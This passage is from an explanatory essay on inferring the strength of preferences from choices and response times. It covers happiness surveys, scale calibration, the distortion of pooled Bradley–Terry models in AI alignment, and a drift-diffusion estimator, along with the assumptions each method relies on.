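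Liu and Netzer also give a condition that allows each group to have its own function. It uses each group's response times to show that one group's average is above its threshold and the other group's average is below its threshold. This ranks the groups only if they have the same threshold or the happier group is more reluctant to say "happy".

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) works out in general what researchers have to assume. Answers and response times reveal only a combination of two unknowns, the distribution of happiness and the function that turns happiness into response time. A researcher can infer that a claim about the distribution is true if it holds for every function the researcher considers possible. The condition on averages requires the function to be the same for both groups and for both answers. Showing that group 1 is happier at every rank, from its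 least happy member to its happiest, also requires the groups to share a function, but that function can differ between the two answers.

Benkert and colleagues apply this to the claim that extra income adds less happiness the richer people are. In Liu and Netzer's survey, the share of people who called themselves happy rose more slowly at higher incomes, but this could just reflect how people turn happiness into answers. Benkert and colleagues therefore combined people with low and high incomes into a group with the same average income as the middle-income group. If the claim is true, the middle-income group should be happier on average than the combined group.

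The data didn't contradict the condition under which extra income adds less and less happiness (p-values between 0.93 and 0.96), and they clearly contradicted the reverse condition. This is some evidence for the claim, but it is limited. Failing to reject the condition doesn't prove that it holds, and the fastest answers slightly violated it. Rejecting the reverse condition doesn't rule out that extra income adds more and more happiness, because that could be true even if the reverse condition fails. The test also assumes that rich and poor people turn happiness into answers and response times in the same way, an assumption Robbins would have objected to.

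*Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) also uses response times, in large representative surveys, to rank how strongly different populations prefer something. Such comparisons are easier to defend than a comparison of Ana with Ben, because personal differences in thresholds or speed can cancel out between two large groups if they are equally common in both.

Daniel Benjamin and colleagues adjust for differences in how people use a scale with calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same thing, such as how dark a circle is. Suppose Ana rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80, and Ben rates the same circles at 40, 55 and 70. Each of his ratings is 30 plus half of hers, so he uses a narrower part of the scale. If he then rates an outcome at 65, the researcher converts this to 70 on Ana's scale.

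This calibrates how people rate darkness. Applying the correction to preferences assumes that Ben also uses half the scale when he rates what he wants, and that a given point on the corrected scale stands for the same utility for both of them. A researcher can test part of this by checking whether a correction based on circles also removes differences in how people rate other things that are the same for everyone, such as the length of a line. If it doesn't, people's use of the scale depends on what they are rating, and the correction is unlikely to work for preferences. Preferences could still be an exception even if the correction passes this test.

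### Estimating an average from one anonymous answer each

AI developers usually pool choices from many people and fit a single Bradley–Terry model to them. Suppose 30 percent of people prefer x to y by 4 units and the other 70 percent prefer y to x by 1 unit. With a boundary of 1, the first group picks x nearly every time and the second picks it 12 percent of the time, so x gets 38 percent of the choices. In the pooled model, y is better by 0.24 units, although x is better by 0.5 units on average. This happens because people who prefer x by 4 units choose it hardly more often than they would if they preferred it by 2, so the choices understate the strength of the minority's preference.

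Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that no analysis of people's choices can fully solve this if each person makes only one choice. They measure the loss by distortion, which is the highest average utility a method could have achieved divided by the average utility it does achieve. In their proof, a small minority gives one special option a utility of 1 and every other option 0, while the majority gives the special option 0 and every other option the same small utility.

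Suppose that this small utility is 0.04, that the minority makes up 9.2 percent of people, and that β, the number that multiplies utility differences in the logistic formula, is 5. Every pair of options then splits the choices evenly, so the data contain no clue about which option is special. Yet its average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times the 0.036 of the others. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

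(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options and each person makes one choice.

Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion of standard training methods can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to its starting point. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model tends to give. They find that, without the mismatch, the distortion of a version of the standard method grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

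Echenique and colleagues avoid the loss by adding response times. They assume that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary, and turn each answer into a number that is positive for x, negative for y, and closer to zero the longer the person took to decide. With a boundary of 1, the number's size is 4.0 after 0.2 seconds, 1.0 after 0.5 seconds, 0.16 after one second and 0.004 after two seconds. Their estimate is the average of these numbers over all people.

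To see why this works, take a person with drift v and boundary b. Write Z for the choice, which is 1 for x and −1 for y, and w(T) for the size that the method assigns to the decision time T. The average of Z is tanh(bv). In this model, a person's choice and decision time are independent once the drift and boundary are given, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. Echenique and colleagues found the one smooth function w whose average is v/tanh(bv) for every v. Therefore

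E[Z·w(T)] = tanh(bv)·v/tanh(bv) = v.

A single answer is a very noisy estimate of one person's drift, but the errors average out over many people, even if their drifts differ and nobody answers twice. In the example, the average estimate approaches 0.3·4 − 0.7·1 = 0.5, which correctly favours x.

But the estimate of 0.5 is correct only if one unit of utility produces the same drift in everyone. Suppose each person prefers their favourite by one unit, and the minority turns utility into evidence four times as fast as the majority. The choices and response times would be the same as before, and so would the estimate. But the true average would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so y would be better. The pooled choices would correctly favour y, while the response times would favour the wrong option.

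Echenique and colleagues say that response times provide the measure of intensity needed to compare people's utilities. The units are comparable across people only because the model assumes the same noise for everyone and equates drift with utility.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, and Echenique and colleagues examine what happens when this is false. They estimate the boundary from the fastest answers, which come mostly from the least careful people, so if boundaries vary, the estimate tends towards the lowest one. Suppose some people have a boundary of 1 and others a boundary of 2. A choice after 3.05 seconds should count as 0.19 for someone with a boundary of 2, but it counts as less than 0.0001 if the researcher sets the boundary at 1. The method then gives almost no weight to the slower answers of careful people.

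If people's boundaries lie close together, the error is small. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each identifiable group, such as people who did the same task or used the same interface. If the estimates clearly differ, a single boundary is wrong. Differences within a group stay hidden if each person answers only once, but asking some people many questions would reveal them.

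Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Two numbers described each person's preferences, one for the size of the reward and one for the delay. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of choices, ignored who had made them, and compared the estimates with a target for the average person. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pairs of numbers are in the same ratio. With samples of 5,000 choices, the method reached about 0.998, while the pooled Bradley–Terry model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. If each pair of numbers is drawn as an arrow, the method's estimate was about 4 degrees from the target and the pooled model's was 6 to 7 degrees from it.

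The improvement is modest, and the comparison doesn't test whether people's units are comparable. To get the target, Echenique and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and averaged the results. Each model measures utility in units of that person's own noise. If two people trade off money and delay in the same way but one has half as much noise, the less noisy person counts twice as much in the average.
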